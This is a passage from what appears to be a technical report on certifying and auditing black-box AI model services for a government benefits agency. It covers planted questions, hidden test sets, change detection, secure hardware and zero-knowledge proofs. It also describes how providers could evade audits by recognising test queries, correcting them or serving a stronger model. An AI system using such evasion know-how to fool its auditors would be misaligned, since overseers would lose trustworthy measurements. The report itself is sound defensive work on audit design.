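The auditor can try to detect such corrections by planting questions that the ordinary service is known to get wrong. In the example, the provider corrects 13 of 35 wrong answers. If it treats planted questions like the others, there is a 96% chance that it corrects at least one of seven. A provider that sends the whole test to a stronger model would probably correct most of them. The planted questions must be ones that the assistant gets wrong every time, because otherwise a correct answer could be luck. The auditor should leave them out of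 the error count because they aren't a random sample. They must also stay secret, because if the agency has already complained about these mistakes, the provider may have fixed them for everyone.

An auditor can send the same questions by two routes, once as the auditor and once as an ordinary user, and compare the answers. A revised version of *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) shows that beyond a certain rate of manipulation, an auditor with only one route can't tell a disguised unfair system from a fair one, however many queries the auditor sends. The paper cites researchers who found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one around the 2024 European elections.

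Because a model's answers vary, the two routes will sometimes differ even if the provider treats them the same. Suppose that in 630 pairs of answers this variation alone would produce 20 pairs with exactly one right answer, ten in favour of each route. If the provider also corrects 13 of the auditor's answers, the split becomes 23 to 10 in favour of the auditor's route. A split at least that favourable to the auditor's route would occur by chance only 1.8% of the time. Marking the second set of answers would take another 53 hours.

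### Prior knowledge of likely answers

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose a check that doesn't require a second route. The auditor privately collects cases with known right answers and rejects any provider whose error count on them exceeds a set limit. In a fairness test, a provider that wants to equalise results between two groups usually has to make some wrong decisions on purpose, and these can push its error count over the limit.

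The auditor's data must be private. If the provider knows what the auditor will count as plausible, it can choose answers that look both fair and accurate, and the check never catches it. Even with private data, providers could conceal differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups in experiments with celebrity photographs and US census records, where the auditor used between 100 and 5,000 cases. As the number of cases grew, the concealable difference shrank to zero when the task was to decide whether the person in a photograph was smiling. Smiling is easy to judge, so honest models make few mistakes and the auditor can set a strict limit. In the other three settings, providers could still conceal some difference.

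This method doesn't suit the agency's test, because a provider that hides errors makes its answers more accurate. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove a similar limit for fairness tests. If the right answers in the auditor's data are already perfectly balanced between the groups, the chance of detecting the provider's changes is zero, because they move its answers no further from the truth. The agency can instead use prior knowledge of which questions the ordinary service gets wrong when it plants questions.

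### Sending the test as ordinary traffic

A provider can't give a test special treatment if it can't tell the test from ordinary use. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) use this idea to detect companies that advertise one model and secretly serve a cheaper version. They warn that a dishonest provider could spot unusual queries and send only those to the genuine model, so their test uses prompts like those of real users and sends each one once. The auditor then generates many answers to the same prompt with a trusted copy of the advertised model, scores all the answers, and finds where the provider's answer ranks among them. Every rank is equally likely if the models are the same, so ranks that bunch together over many prompts indicate that the provider is serving something else.

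The agency has no trusted copy of the closed model, so it can't run this test, but it can send its questions just as unobtrusively. The auditor should use the agency's account and send the questions at the pace of normal traffic. Once the service is live, it will handle about 1,300 questions a day, and 45 more each day for a fortnight would hardly stand out. Asking each question 20 times to measure consistency would look odd, unless the agency's wrapper also repeats citizens' questions that way.

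After launch, the agency can keep the answers that citizens received, and the auditor can draw 630 of them at random for marking instead of sending test questions. The provider gave those answers before the auditor chose the sample, so it can improve the result only by giving citizens better answers. Before launch, a pilot with real citizens can serve the same purpose on a smaller scale.

An outside regulator won't have such a log, but several organisations could pool their questions. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which organisations such as hospitals or employers each query the model with their own private cases and share only counts, such as how many people in each group got a positive decision. The paper assumes that the provider can't distinguish these cases from regular traffic, but pooling adds the risk that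 the provider could recruit one of the auditors. In an example with 20 honest auditors, two dishonest ones made a model with a gap of 23 percentage points between groups look fair by inventing their counts.

The defence is to collect the counts in small rounds and give less weight to auditors whose new counts don't fit their earlier ones. Dishonest auditors' counts shift between rounds because they have to keep adjusting to cancel out the others, whereas honest auditors keep drawing from the same cases. In the experiments, no moderately or very unfair model passed as fair, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. Models only slightly over the limit were harder to catch. The design assumes that dishonest auditors don't coordinate, which seems optimistic if the same provider recruited them all.

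### Hiding the test in a larger set

A regulator that can't disguise its queries can sometimes order the provider to cooperate. For this case, Godinot and colleagues' 2026 paper proposes a protocol that hides the test questions among many others. The regulator and the provider agree on a large set of candidate questions, and the provider answers them all. The provider then commits to its table of answers by sending the regulator a digest, a short code computed from the table that lets the regulator check that the table hasn't changed. Finally, the regulator picks a random subset of the questions and looks up only those answers, without revealing which ones it picked.

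The last step uses a cryptographic method called private information retrieval. The regulator writes a list with a 1 at the position it wants and 0 everywhere else, encrypts it and sends it to the provider. The provider multiplies the encrypted list by its table without being able to read the list, and returns a result that only the regulator can decrypt. In the reported timings, one lookup took about a thousandth of a second for a 128-kilobyte table and 3.6 seconds for an eight-gigabyte table. These tables held yes-or-no decisions, so paragraphs of benefits advice would need much more space per answer.

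The paper calculates what a provider would have to do to hide half of its gap between two groups. The candidate set was twice the size of the test, and the detection rates assume 50 check questions with q at 0.8:

| Data and groups | Changes in an ordinary test | Changes with a hidden test | Detection in an ordinary test | Detection with a hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card defaults, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
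| Reoffending predictions, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Hate speech on Twitter, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

These gains are less certain than they look because they assume a cautious provider. The chance of detection depends on the share of answers the provider alters, and a larger candidate set doesn't raise that share by itself. The share doubles here because the calculation assumes the provider erases its whole gap, instead of half, to guard against an unlucky draw. The theorem shows that this many changes would be enough for the provider to pass reliably, but it doesn't prove that fewer would fail. A provider that accepts more risk could therefore alter fewer answers and be harder to catch.

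Hiding the test makes it much harder for the provider to correct answers by hand. If the candidate set were the agency's full log, the provider would have to correct about 1,650 answers instead of 13, and checking all 80,000 to find the errors would take around 6,700 hours. But a provider can still manipulate the entire candidate set, as Godinot and colleagues acknowledge. It could answer the whole log with a stronger model than citizens get, so the check questions would be as necessary as before.

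The protocol requires the provider to agree on the candidate set, answer every question in it and run the retrieval software. In return, the provider reveals no more answers than in an ordinary test. This secrecy matters much less to a company that sells answers than to one that regards its decisions as a trade secret. The agency can get the same protection against test recognition without cryptography by buying answers to all 80,000 logged questions and letting the auditor choose 630 afterwards. This would cost about $4,800 at the GPT-6 Astra prices used earlier.

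### Test questions that the provider has already seen

A test can lose its validity even if everyone is honest. An auditor with only query access has to show the provider every question it asks. If the provider later trains on its customers' traffic, it may train on the test questions too. Godinot and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that a provider could deliberately train a flexible model to give the answers the auditor expects. Ordinary training can unintentionally have a milder version of the same effect.

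A test report that lists the assistant's mistakes can make a repeat test more misleading than revealing the questions alone would. Suppose the assistant gets 35 of 630 answers wrong, the agency sends the provider a list of the mistakes, and the provider fixes all 35. If the auditor repeats the same test and finds no errors, the binomial upper bound on the error rate is about 0.5%. But if the fixes don't help with any other questions, the error rate over the full log is still about 5.5%. The tested questions are no longer exchangeable with the untested ones, because the provider has worked on them specifically. The agency can cause the same problem if its staff adjust the system prompt until the assistant passes.

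The remedy is to draw fresh questions for every test. The agency's log has enough for 126 separate tests of 630 questions each. Reusing old questions would save only a little time, because caseworkers would already know the right answers but would still have to read and mark the new replies.

The auditor should also hold back a random part of the log from both the provider and the people who configure the assistant. These held-back questions can reveal whether an old test has leaked. If the assistant makes no errors on 630 old questions and 35 on 630 held-back ones, the old test no longer measures its general error rate. Each held-back question works only once, because asking it shows it to the provider. A contract that forbids training on the agency's traffic can slow the loss of usable questions, and EU rules provide a way to have logging switched off. But an auditor with only query access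 can't check that the provider has complied with either.

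## Model updates and how long a certificate stays valid

Fresh questions show how the assistant performs during the test, but the agency will use it for months afterwards. In that time, the provider may change almost any part of the service without changing the product's name.

### What can change behind one name

The most obvious change is further training, which alters the weights. A provider can also quantize the model, which means storing each weight in fewer bits. This makes the model cheaper to run but can make its answers worse. The provider can also rewrite the system prompt, adjust the filters that screen requests, shorten the model's reasoning or route requests to different servers.

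Some changes are accidental. In its incident report *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that bugs had degraded some answers from Claude Sonnet 4 between August 5 and September 4, 2025, and that a separate bug had affected Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), which summarises the company's later explanation, Anthropic had sent some requests to the wrong servers, misconfigured other servers in a way that corrupted their output, and hit a hidden fault in a compiler, the software that translates a model's calculations for a particular chip. In the worst hour, the routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

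A promise to keep the weights fixed, such as the one Anthropic makes for its model IDs, doesn't prevent faults like these. Suppose the agency's assistant normally gets 3% of answers wrong, but 16% of requests go to faulty servers where it gets 20% wrong. The overall error rate is then 0.84 × 3% + 0.16 × 20%, or 5.7%, which is over the agency's limit.

Other changes are deliberate. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes three changes that made its coding tool worse. In March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. Later that month, it tried to clear old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug kept clearing reasoning on every turn. In April, it added a system prompt instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem with that instruction, but scores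 later fell by 3% on one test in a broader set. Anthropic has since reversed or fixed all three changes. None of them affected the developer interface, so an auditor who tested the underlying model there would have found nothing wrong.

Providers don't always know right away what has happened. When OpenAI posted *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) on October 27, it was still investigating, and its first notice didn't make clear whether answers had become worse or only slower.

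Retiring a model can also end its certificate, even if the old name still works. In January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a newer model twice the size, Ministral-3-14B. It announced this in a public changelog, but a customer who didn't read it could have kept relying on a certificate for a model it was no longer using. The agency should ask for a contract that requires notice of any planned change and keeps the old snapshot running until the new one passes its test. The marking alone takes one caseworker about a week and a half, so a month's overlap seems reasonable.

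### Detecting a change

Change detection is a two-sample test. The auditor collects responses to the same input before and after a possible change, and tests whether both sets could plausibly have come from the same distribution. Requiring identical text wouldn't work, because an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a very cheap test of this kind. They send the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. Even these vary a little between identical requests, partly because a server processes several customers' requests together. The test therefore averages each token's log-probability over several requests and calculates:

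> S = average over all tokens of |mean log-probability before − mean log-probability after|

If the probability of one token falls from 70% to 40%, for example, its log-probability falls by 0.56. To find out whether S is larger than chance would explain, the auditor runs a permutation test, which pools the old and new responses, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of the original size, and recalculates S for each split. If the model hasn't changed, the responses are exchangeable, so the real split should look like any of the random ones. If 10 of 1,000 random splits give an S at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 1%.

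In the laboratory, the method could detect a single step of further training. Chauvin and colleagues tested it on 58 altered versions they made of each of five small open models. Its AUROC, here the chance that an altered model gets a higher test score than an unaltered one, was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test that repeatedly asks 100 algebra questions. At GPT-4.1 prices, running the method every hour for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $332 for the algebra test.

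They then monitored 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as one provider serves it) every hour for more than four months in 2025, and collected over 1.7 million responses. Nobody could tell them when a model had really changed, so they used a stricter rule than in the laboratory. Each hour, they compared two adjacent windows of 24 responses. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The rule flagged 37 suspected changes:

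| Provider | Endpoints | Changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 189 | 37 | 0.86 |

Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with public weights, which customers might expect to be more stable.

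The zero for OpenAI is encouraging, but it covers a total of only 6.9 years of monitoring across 19 endpoints. If changes occurred independently, a true rate as high as 0.43 per endpoint per year would still produce a zero 5% of the time. The rule also misses small changes, because an S of 1.0 means token probabilities have typically risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7. A provider that introduced a change gradually over several weeks might never trigger the rule.

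The agency's main obstacle is that the strongest closed models no longer return log-probabilities. Even among the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a service that resells access to hundreds of models, only 23% returned them.

### Detecting a change from text alone

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, February 2026) introduced a method that needs only the output text. It uses border inputs, for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the reply. At a temperature of zero, a model normally gives its most likely token every time. When tokens are nearly tied, tiny variations in the calculation can change which one is chosen, so the first token varies between repeated requests. Even a very small change to the weights can break the tie, and the first token is then the same every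 time.

The auditor finds border inputs by sending many one-token prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one reply. The auditor then samples each border input 50 times and records which tokens it produces. Later, the auditor takes a few new samples to see whether the same tokens still appear.

Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two tokens, and an auditor raises the alarm whenever a token seen in 50 reference samples is missing from the new ones. If a change leaves only one token, the auditor misses the change only if all 50 reference samples gave that token, which has a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰. False alarms are much more likely, because three new samples from an unchanged model will all give the same token a quarter of the time. Ten new samples would cut the false alarm rate to 0.2%. Chauvin and colleagues instead use five border inputs with three new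 samples each, and average the differences in token frequencies.

With those settings, the method reached an AUROC of 0.9 on altered open models, and hourly tests cost $2.20 a year. The best competing method that used only text reached 0.88 and cost $67. Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 commercial endpoints and found border inputs on 78% of them. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, including Together AI's redirection of Mistral-7B. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, although most of these endpoints were cheap services and the agency's provider may be more careful.

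The method works less well on the models the agency is most likely to buy. It requires a low temperature, which developers can't set on several of the newest closed models. It also requires access to the first token the model generates, which on GPT-6 Astra is part of the hidden reasoning. Chauvin and colleagues had to drop two endpoints for the same reason.

### Comparing a service with a reference model

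Other tests check whether a service is running the model it advertises. The rank-based uniformity test from Zhu and colleagues needs a trusted copy of the model, so it works only for models with public weights. It is also weak against subtle substitutions. When a provider secretly served 8-bit versions of two small models, neither this test nor competing tests could reliably detect the change.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test for relays, which are companies that resell access to other companies' models. The test doesn't need the weights. It asks the model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because different models have different habits when they make such choices. For each of five prompts, the auditor records 1,000 replies from the official service, then compares them with 50 replies from the relay.

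If the official service picked blue 700 times out of 1,000 and the relay picked it 20 times out of 50, a chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 8 in a million. A substitute may match the real model on some prompts but not others, so the relay test combines the p-values from the five prompts with a formula that gives the most weight to the smallest. Miao and colleagues tried the relay test on all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another, including closed models such as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In a closer study of four models, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. One audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

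The relay test uses the official service as its trusted reference, so it would help an agency that bought its model through a reseller, but not one that bought directly from the provider. The best substitute available to a direct buyer is the service's own earlier replies. The auditor could record 5,000 replies during the certification test and use them as the reference for the rest of the year. For GPT-6 Sol, this would cost $0.69, plus 3.5 cents for each later check. The checks would show whether the model still behaved as it did during the certification test, but not whether it was the advertised model at that time. Proving that would take cryptography and the provider's cooperation.

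### What an alarm means for the error rate

None of these tests measures whether answers are correct, so a change they detect may be harmless or even an improvement. When Zhu and colleagues examined one provider's copy of a Mistral model, a rival test that compares text character by character flagged it every time because each answer was missing a space at the start. In the relay study, DeepSeek Flash failed at least 99% of audits after Miao and colleagues made changes such as asking for lowercase answers, although the underlying model was the same.

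After a real change to the model, the auditor should run the certification test again rather than compare error rates before and after. Certifying the new version from scratch takes 630 marked answers, while having an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 3% to 5% takes about 1,190 from each version.

If a change detector finds nothing, that is also weak evidence that a certificate is still valid. A test of the first token can miss a change that affects only the length of answers, as Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge in their work on log-probabilities. Sending "x" to Anthropic's developer interface in spring 2026 would have revealed none of the three problems in its coding tool, because they arose in the product around the model. One of them also appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. And if benefit rules change while the assistant stays the same, its error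 rate can rise without the detector finding any change.

### The cost of renewal

If the provider releases a new version every month and the agency tests each one with 630 labelled answers, a year's testing takes 7,560 answers. Marking them would take 630 hours and cost about $31,500 at $50 an hour.

Repeated testing also gives chance more opportunities to mislead. If each of the twelve versions has an error rate just over 5%, and each test has a 5% chance of passing it, the chance of at least one wrong certificate is:

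> 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

This is the worst case, in which all twelve versions exceed the limit. A version that meets the limit can't receive a wrong certificate, so if only two of the twelve exceed it, the chance of issuing at least one wrong certificate is at most about 10%. But the worst case is realistic if a provider whose assistant fails keeps making small adjustments and resubmitting it until it passes. The auditor should therefore count every attempt, including the failures.

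The usual remedy is to split the 5% error budget among the versions, so that each of the twelve tests has at most a 0.42% chance of passing a bad assistant. The chance of any wrong certificate is then at most the sum, 5%, even if the results aren't independent. The planning formula that gave 630 labelled answers now gives about 1,290 for each test. If nobody knows how many versions there will be, the auditor can give each test half of the remaining budget, starting with 2.5%. The sum never exceeds 5%, but each test needs more answers than the one before, and the sixth would need about 1,730.

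Whether the agency needs a guarantee about all twelve versions together depends on what the certificate is for. An ordinary 5% test is enough for a citizen who asks a question today, because they depend only on the current version. An insurer who covers the whole year's mistakes has more reason to want the joint guarantee.

Wrongful refusals accumulate too. An assistant with a steady 3% error rate has an 80% chance of passing each 630-answer test, so it has a 93% chance of failing at least one of twelve. To have an 80% chance of passing all twelve, it would need tests of about 1,280 answers each at the ordinary 5% level, or 2,170 if the error budget also applies. If tests have to be that large, the agency would do better to accept fewer updates.

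### Monitoring between full tests

The agency can save most of this work by retesting only when there is a reason to. A daily check of the model's behavior costs a few cents, but it needs a strict threshold for raising an alarm. At the usual 5% significance level, it would raise about 18 false alarms a year, each of which could lead to 53 hours of unnecessary marking. At 0.1%, it would raise about one every three years. The auditor can also repeat the check the next day before ordering a full test, since a brief fault may already be over.

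Because change detectors miss so much, caseworkers should also check a small random sample of the answers citizens receive. With 100 answers a month, the agency might order a full test whenever eight or more are wrong. An assistant with a 3% error rate would trigger a full test in about 1% of months. If the rate jumped to 10%, the first month's sample would trigger one 79% of the time, but if it rose only to 6%, the chance would be 25%. Small samples can detect a serious failure quickly, but they can't keep a 5% certificate up to date by themselves. A sequential test that combines evidence across months would be better at detecting a small, lasting rise.

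The monthly samples take 100 hours of marking a year. Together with two full tests, they require 2,460 labelled answers, about a third of what monthly certification would need. The certificate should list the events that suspend it, such as a new snapshot, a confirmed alarm or a bad monthly sample. Otherwise, the agency and the provider will have to argue about suspension while the assistant is still answering citizens.

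### From one version to the next

A provider's good test record can't establish, without further assumptions, that its next version needs less thorough testing. Luo and Barber (2024) explain why in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*. They distinguish the error rate of one trained model from the average error rate of all the models that the same training process could produce from different training data. An auditor with fresh labelled examples can easily test a single model, but testing the process is much harder because each trained model is only one draw from it.

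Their main theorem limits how often any valid test can certify a good process. The auditor in the theorem can run the training process as often as they like, but can't analyse how it works. Suppose they have N labelled examples, and training one model takes n. For large N, the limit is approximately:

> chance of certifying ≤ a × (1 + (t − r)/(m − t))^(N/n)

Suppose a test is allowed at most a 5% chance of wrongly certifying a bad training process, meaning one whose models have an average error rate above 5%. Suppose also that a single model's error rate could be as high as 100%. With only enough data to train one model, the test has at most a 5.3% chance of certifying even a perfect process, barely more than its allowed chance of certifying a bad one.

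To be sure of certifying a perfect process, the auditor needs enough data to train 59 separate models. Luo and Barber show that the simplest test is nearly the best possible in this case. The auditor trains each model on its own batch of data and asks it one new question. The zero-error test of a single assistant also required 59 correct answers. The number is the same because the auditor is now testing the process instead of an assistant, and each newly trained model supplies one answer.

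Luo and Barber prove that the same limit applies even when the training process is stable in the ordinary sense, meaning that small changes to the data make little difference. It would apply, for example, if a provider could guarantee that removing any one of a million training examples would change whether the model answers a new question correctly in at most two cases per million. Testing one model reveals much about the others only if the process is so stable that it produces models with practically the same error rate every time.

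The agency is in a weaker position than the auditor in the theorem, because it can't run the provider's training and sees only the versions the provider releases. Successive versions usually have a lot in common, so it may be reasonable to expect the next one to be good, but that expectation depends on an assumption about the provider, not on the test results. Even if the agency knew that twelve versions in a row had met the limit, and could treat them as independent draws from one process, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that at most 22% of versions from that process would fail to meet it. The thirteenth might also come from a different training method, and then that figure wouldn't apply.

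## Technical access that settles what queries cannot

Many gaps in a query-only certificate come from things the provider knows and the auditor doesn't, such as what users ask and which version of the model answered. A provider could close several of these gaps without handing over the model. For each one, the table lists the least additional access that would help an auditor who can already send queries.

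| What queries leave open | Least extra access that helps | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Which questions people send in real use | A random sample of traffic, or topic counts if only the mix has changed | What people will ask next year |
| Whether the tested version is the one answering | A fixed snapshot and a change log, if the auditor trusts the provider. Otherwise, a commitment to the weights plus secure hardware or proofs | Whether the answers are right |
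| How confident the model is, at a reasonable cost | Log-probabilities and control of sampling | Whether confidence matches accuracy |
| Whether rare failures exist | Internal activity, gradients and fine-tuning | How often users will trigger them |
| Why the model fails | Training information and the provider's own test results | How the finished model behaves |

### Samples of real traffic

The agency can keep the answers its citizens received and draw its own sample. A regulator checking a consumer chat product has to ask the provider for a sample, and the provider might choose flattering conversations. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, proposes random sampling from records that the provider committed to beforehand. In a simple version, the provider sends the regulator a cryptographic digest of each day's log,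 and the regulator picks random records for the provider to produce. If the provider had edited a record after sending the digest, the two would no longer match. The provider could still keep bad conversations out of the log, but MIRI's design doesn't depend on that log because it collects its evidence with taps on the network.

Real conversations contain names, illnesses and bank details. If the auditor needs only the mix of questions, the provider can release counts under differential privacy. This method adds random noise to published figures so that adding or removing any one conversation barely affects the result. One conversation can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε gives stronger protection. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), a study of how people use AI image tools, released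 all its statistics with a total ε of at most 0.04, which limits the change to about 4%. The noise ruled out precise comparisons between some kinds of use.

The noise does little harm to simple counts from a large log. The standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 35 when ε is 0.04. If 12,000 of the agency's 40,000 monthly questions come from complicated households, an error of 35 changes their share by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the count is accurate enough to reweight an old test for the new mix. The same noise would make an error count useless, since the result of the 630-answer test depends on whether there are 22 errors or 23. To measure the error rate in use, somebody has to read real answers, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.

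The protection may also be weaker than it sounds. *Urania* (2025), a system for summarising AI conversations under differential privacy, protects single conversations and leaves protecting whole users as an open problem. For a citizen who sent six questions, an ε of 0.04 per question adds up to 0.24, which allows a change of 27%.

### Committing to a version

Snapshots and change logs are easy for a provider to supply, but the auditor has to take the provider's word for them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found no software-based method that reliably catches a determined provider secretly swapping models. Swapping models on a random subset of requests greatly weakened the statistical tests. Tests have improved since then. *API-TAIL* (2026) detected a provider that swapped the model on 10% of requests, using a few hundred queries, and met its false-alarm target on all 26 honest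 services it checked in their plain form. But the auditor needs a copy of the advertised model to score the replies on their own hardware, so the test can't check a closed model.

A provider can offer stronger evidence by publishing a cryptographic commitment, a digest of the model's weights, so that it can't later pass off different weights as the committed ones. The commitment alone doesn't show that the committed model produces the answers users receive. Showing that requires secure hardware or a mathematical proof that links each answer to the committed weights.

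A provider that saw the test questions before committing to a model could fit one to them and then truthfully prove a perfect score. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), which examines weak assumptions in cryptographic certificates for models, endorses a design by Kang and colleagues that prevents this. The provider commits to its model and the client commits to its questions before the client reveals them, so neither side can adapt to the other.

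### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that protects it even from the computer's owner. In a process called attestation, the chip computes a digest of the software and data loaded there and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. If the signed digest covers the weights and matches the provider's commitment, the auditor knows which model ran.

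*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies this to whole tests. The provider loads its model into the sealed area, the auditor loads the questions and the marking program, and the hardware signs the result for a public register. The design aims to keep the model and the questions confidential, which would let an auditor reuse the questions after an update. The prototype ran common benchmarks on Llama-3.1, an open model. Caseworkers would still have to mark benefits advice, and the result would cover only the test unless the provider also ran the live service on attested hardware.

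Attestation already works in commercial services. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes Google's Private AI Compute, which has had a published design since November 2025 for serving models on attested versions of Google's own AI chips. It also mentions a scheme that Anthropic published with Pattern Labs in June 2025. But Google's system compares each machine with "internal reference values", so on that description the check gives more assurance to Google than to an outside auditor. As *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* points out, outsiders need verifiable measurements of both the weights and the serving software.

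Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation only moves the trust to the chip vendor's keys and firmware, and to the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from physical traces such as timing. That seems a good trade for the agency, because a chipmaker has little reason to help a provider hide a cheaper model, but it might not be for two governments checking each other's data centres.

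### Proofs that a model produced an answer

A zero-knowledge proof can show that the committed weights produced an answer without revealing the weights. The provider does the full calculation, and the auditor checks it with far less work. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in a language model, shows how this is possible. Suppose the provider claims that multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of whole numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C. Recalculating C the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. Instead, the auditor can pick a random column of 1,000 numbers, r, and check that

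> A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes only three million. Suppose all the arithmetic keeps just the remainder after division by a large prime p, and the auditor picks the numbers in r at random from all possible remainders. A wrong C then passes with probability at most 1/p. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime that makes this limit about one in two billion. Full proof systems use more elaborate random checks to cover every step of the model.

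The checks need exact whole-number arithmetic. Ordinary servers use rounded decimals, and the rounding can vary with how many requests a server handles at once. Most proof systems therefore replace the model with an integer version. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A certificate backed by such proofs has to cover the integer version, and citizens have to get their answers from that version.

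The systems have grown quickly. zkLLM dates from 2024, and *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) calls it the first to handle a language model with 13 billion parameters (weights). Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve. Anthropic has also released FlashProve as open-source software, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

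| System | Largest model in its tests | Reported cost | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes for 2,048 tokens | Slow |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, or 41 to 50 times the normal computing time across its tests | Doesn't hide the weights |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 71 to 93 times the time a normal server takes to read the same text | By default, checks one token per proof |
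| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion for its main result, with partial tests on models of up to 30 billion | 450 seconds of GPU time per proof | Tolerates many wrong steps |

The ratios for Sable and FlashProve use different baselines, so they don't show which is faster. Sable proves a whole reply, including the random choice of words, but about 19,000 proofs would leak enough to reveal the weights, so Solberg recommends it for open models. FlashProve hides the weights, but according to Solberg it doesn't check the random choice of words or detect when the provider has cut a reply short.

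Song's system works with the ordinary rounded arithmetic, so it needs no integer version. It checks a random selection of steps and accepts small rounding differences. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every response and still pass. An income limit is only a few tokens long, so that tolerance is much too loose for the agency. Lowering it to 10% would multiply the work of proving by about 6.6, and the provider could still change a number.

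The agency would need proofs for only a random sample of answers. Suppose the provider secretly used another model for 5% of its answers. If the agency demanded proofs for 59 past answers chosen at random, there would be a 95% chance of picking at least one that the provider couldn't prove. Solberg estimates that a 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents, so 59 would cost less than $4. That estimate is for a model with 32 billion parameters, and proofs for the strongest closed models would probably cost far more.

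Even a perfect proof leaves some things unverified. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a provider can commit to a model that looks large but needs only a small model's computation. The proofs are still valid because they connect the answer to the committed weights and don't measure how much computation it took. This would cheat a buyer who pays for size, but it doesn't affect an error-rate certificate, since the auditor tested those same weights. An outdated handbook is a bigger worry for the agency, because Song's proofs don't cover whether the results from outside tools are true. A correct calculation based on last year's page would pass.

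Providers can also prove a model's test score. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) proposed a way to prove that a model with private weights reaches a certain benchmark score, then check during use that the same weights produce the answers. This suits tests that a program can mark. For benefits advice, a proof could show which weights produced the 630 answers, but caseworkers would still have to decide how many were right.

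### Log-probabilities and control of sampling

Measuring precisely how often a model gives a particular answer can cost up to $576 if the auditor has to sample repeatedly. With access to log-probabilities, the auditor can read the probability of a short answer from one query that costs about six cents.

Log-probabilities work well for a model that answers directly, but less well for one that reasons first, because the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning before it. A model that has reasoned its way to "eight weeks" may give those words a probability of 99%, even if it would reach "four weeks" in most other attempts. The auditor would still need several attempts to see this.

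Access to the model's internal activity might remove the need to collect repeated answers. Tlaie and Farrell list semantic entropy probes, which use internal activity to measure how often a model makes things up. If such a probe worked as well as 20 repeated answers, it could save the agency up to $45,600 a month at the prices used earlier. The provider would have to run the probe on its own servers and return a score with each answer. Auditors would have to test that score, because neither log-probabilities nor probes are calibrated automatically, but they could use the same bins and marked answers as for any other confidence number.

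Control over sampling is a smaller request. A low temperature makes the cheapest text-only change detector usable again, and a fixed random seed makes a disputed answer easier to reproduce, though rounding differences between runs could still occasionally change a word.

### How much more internal access finds

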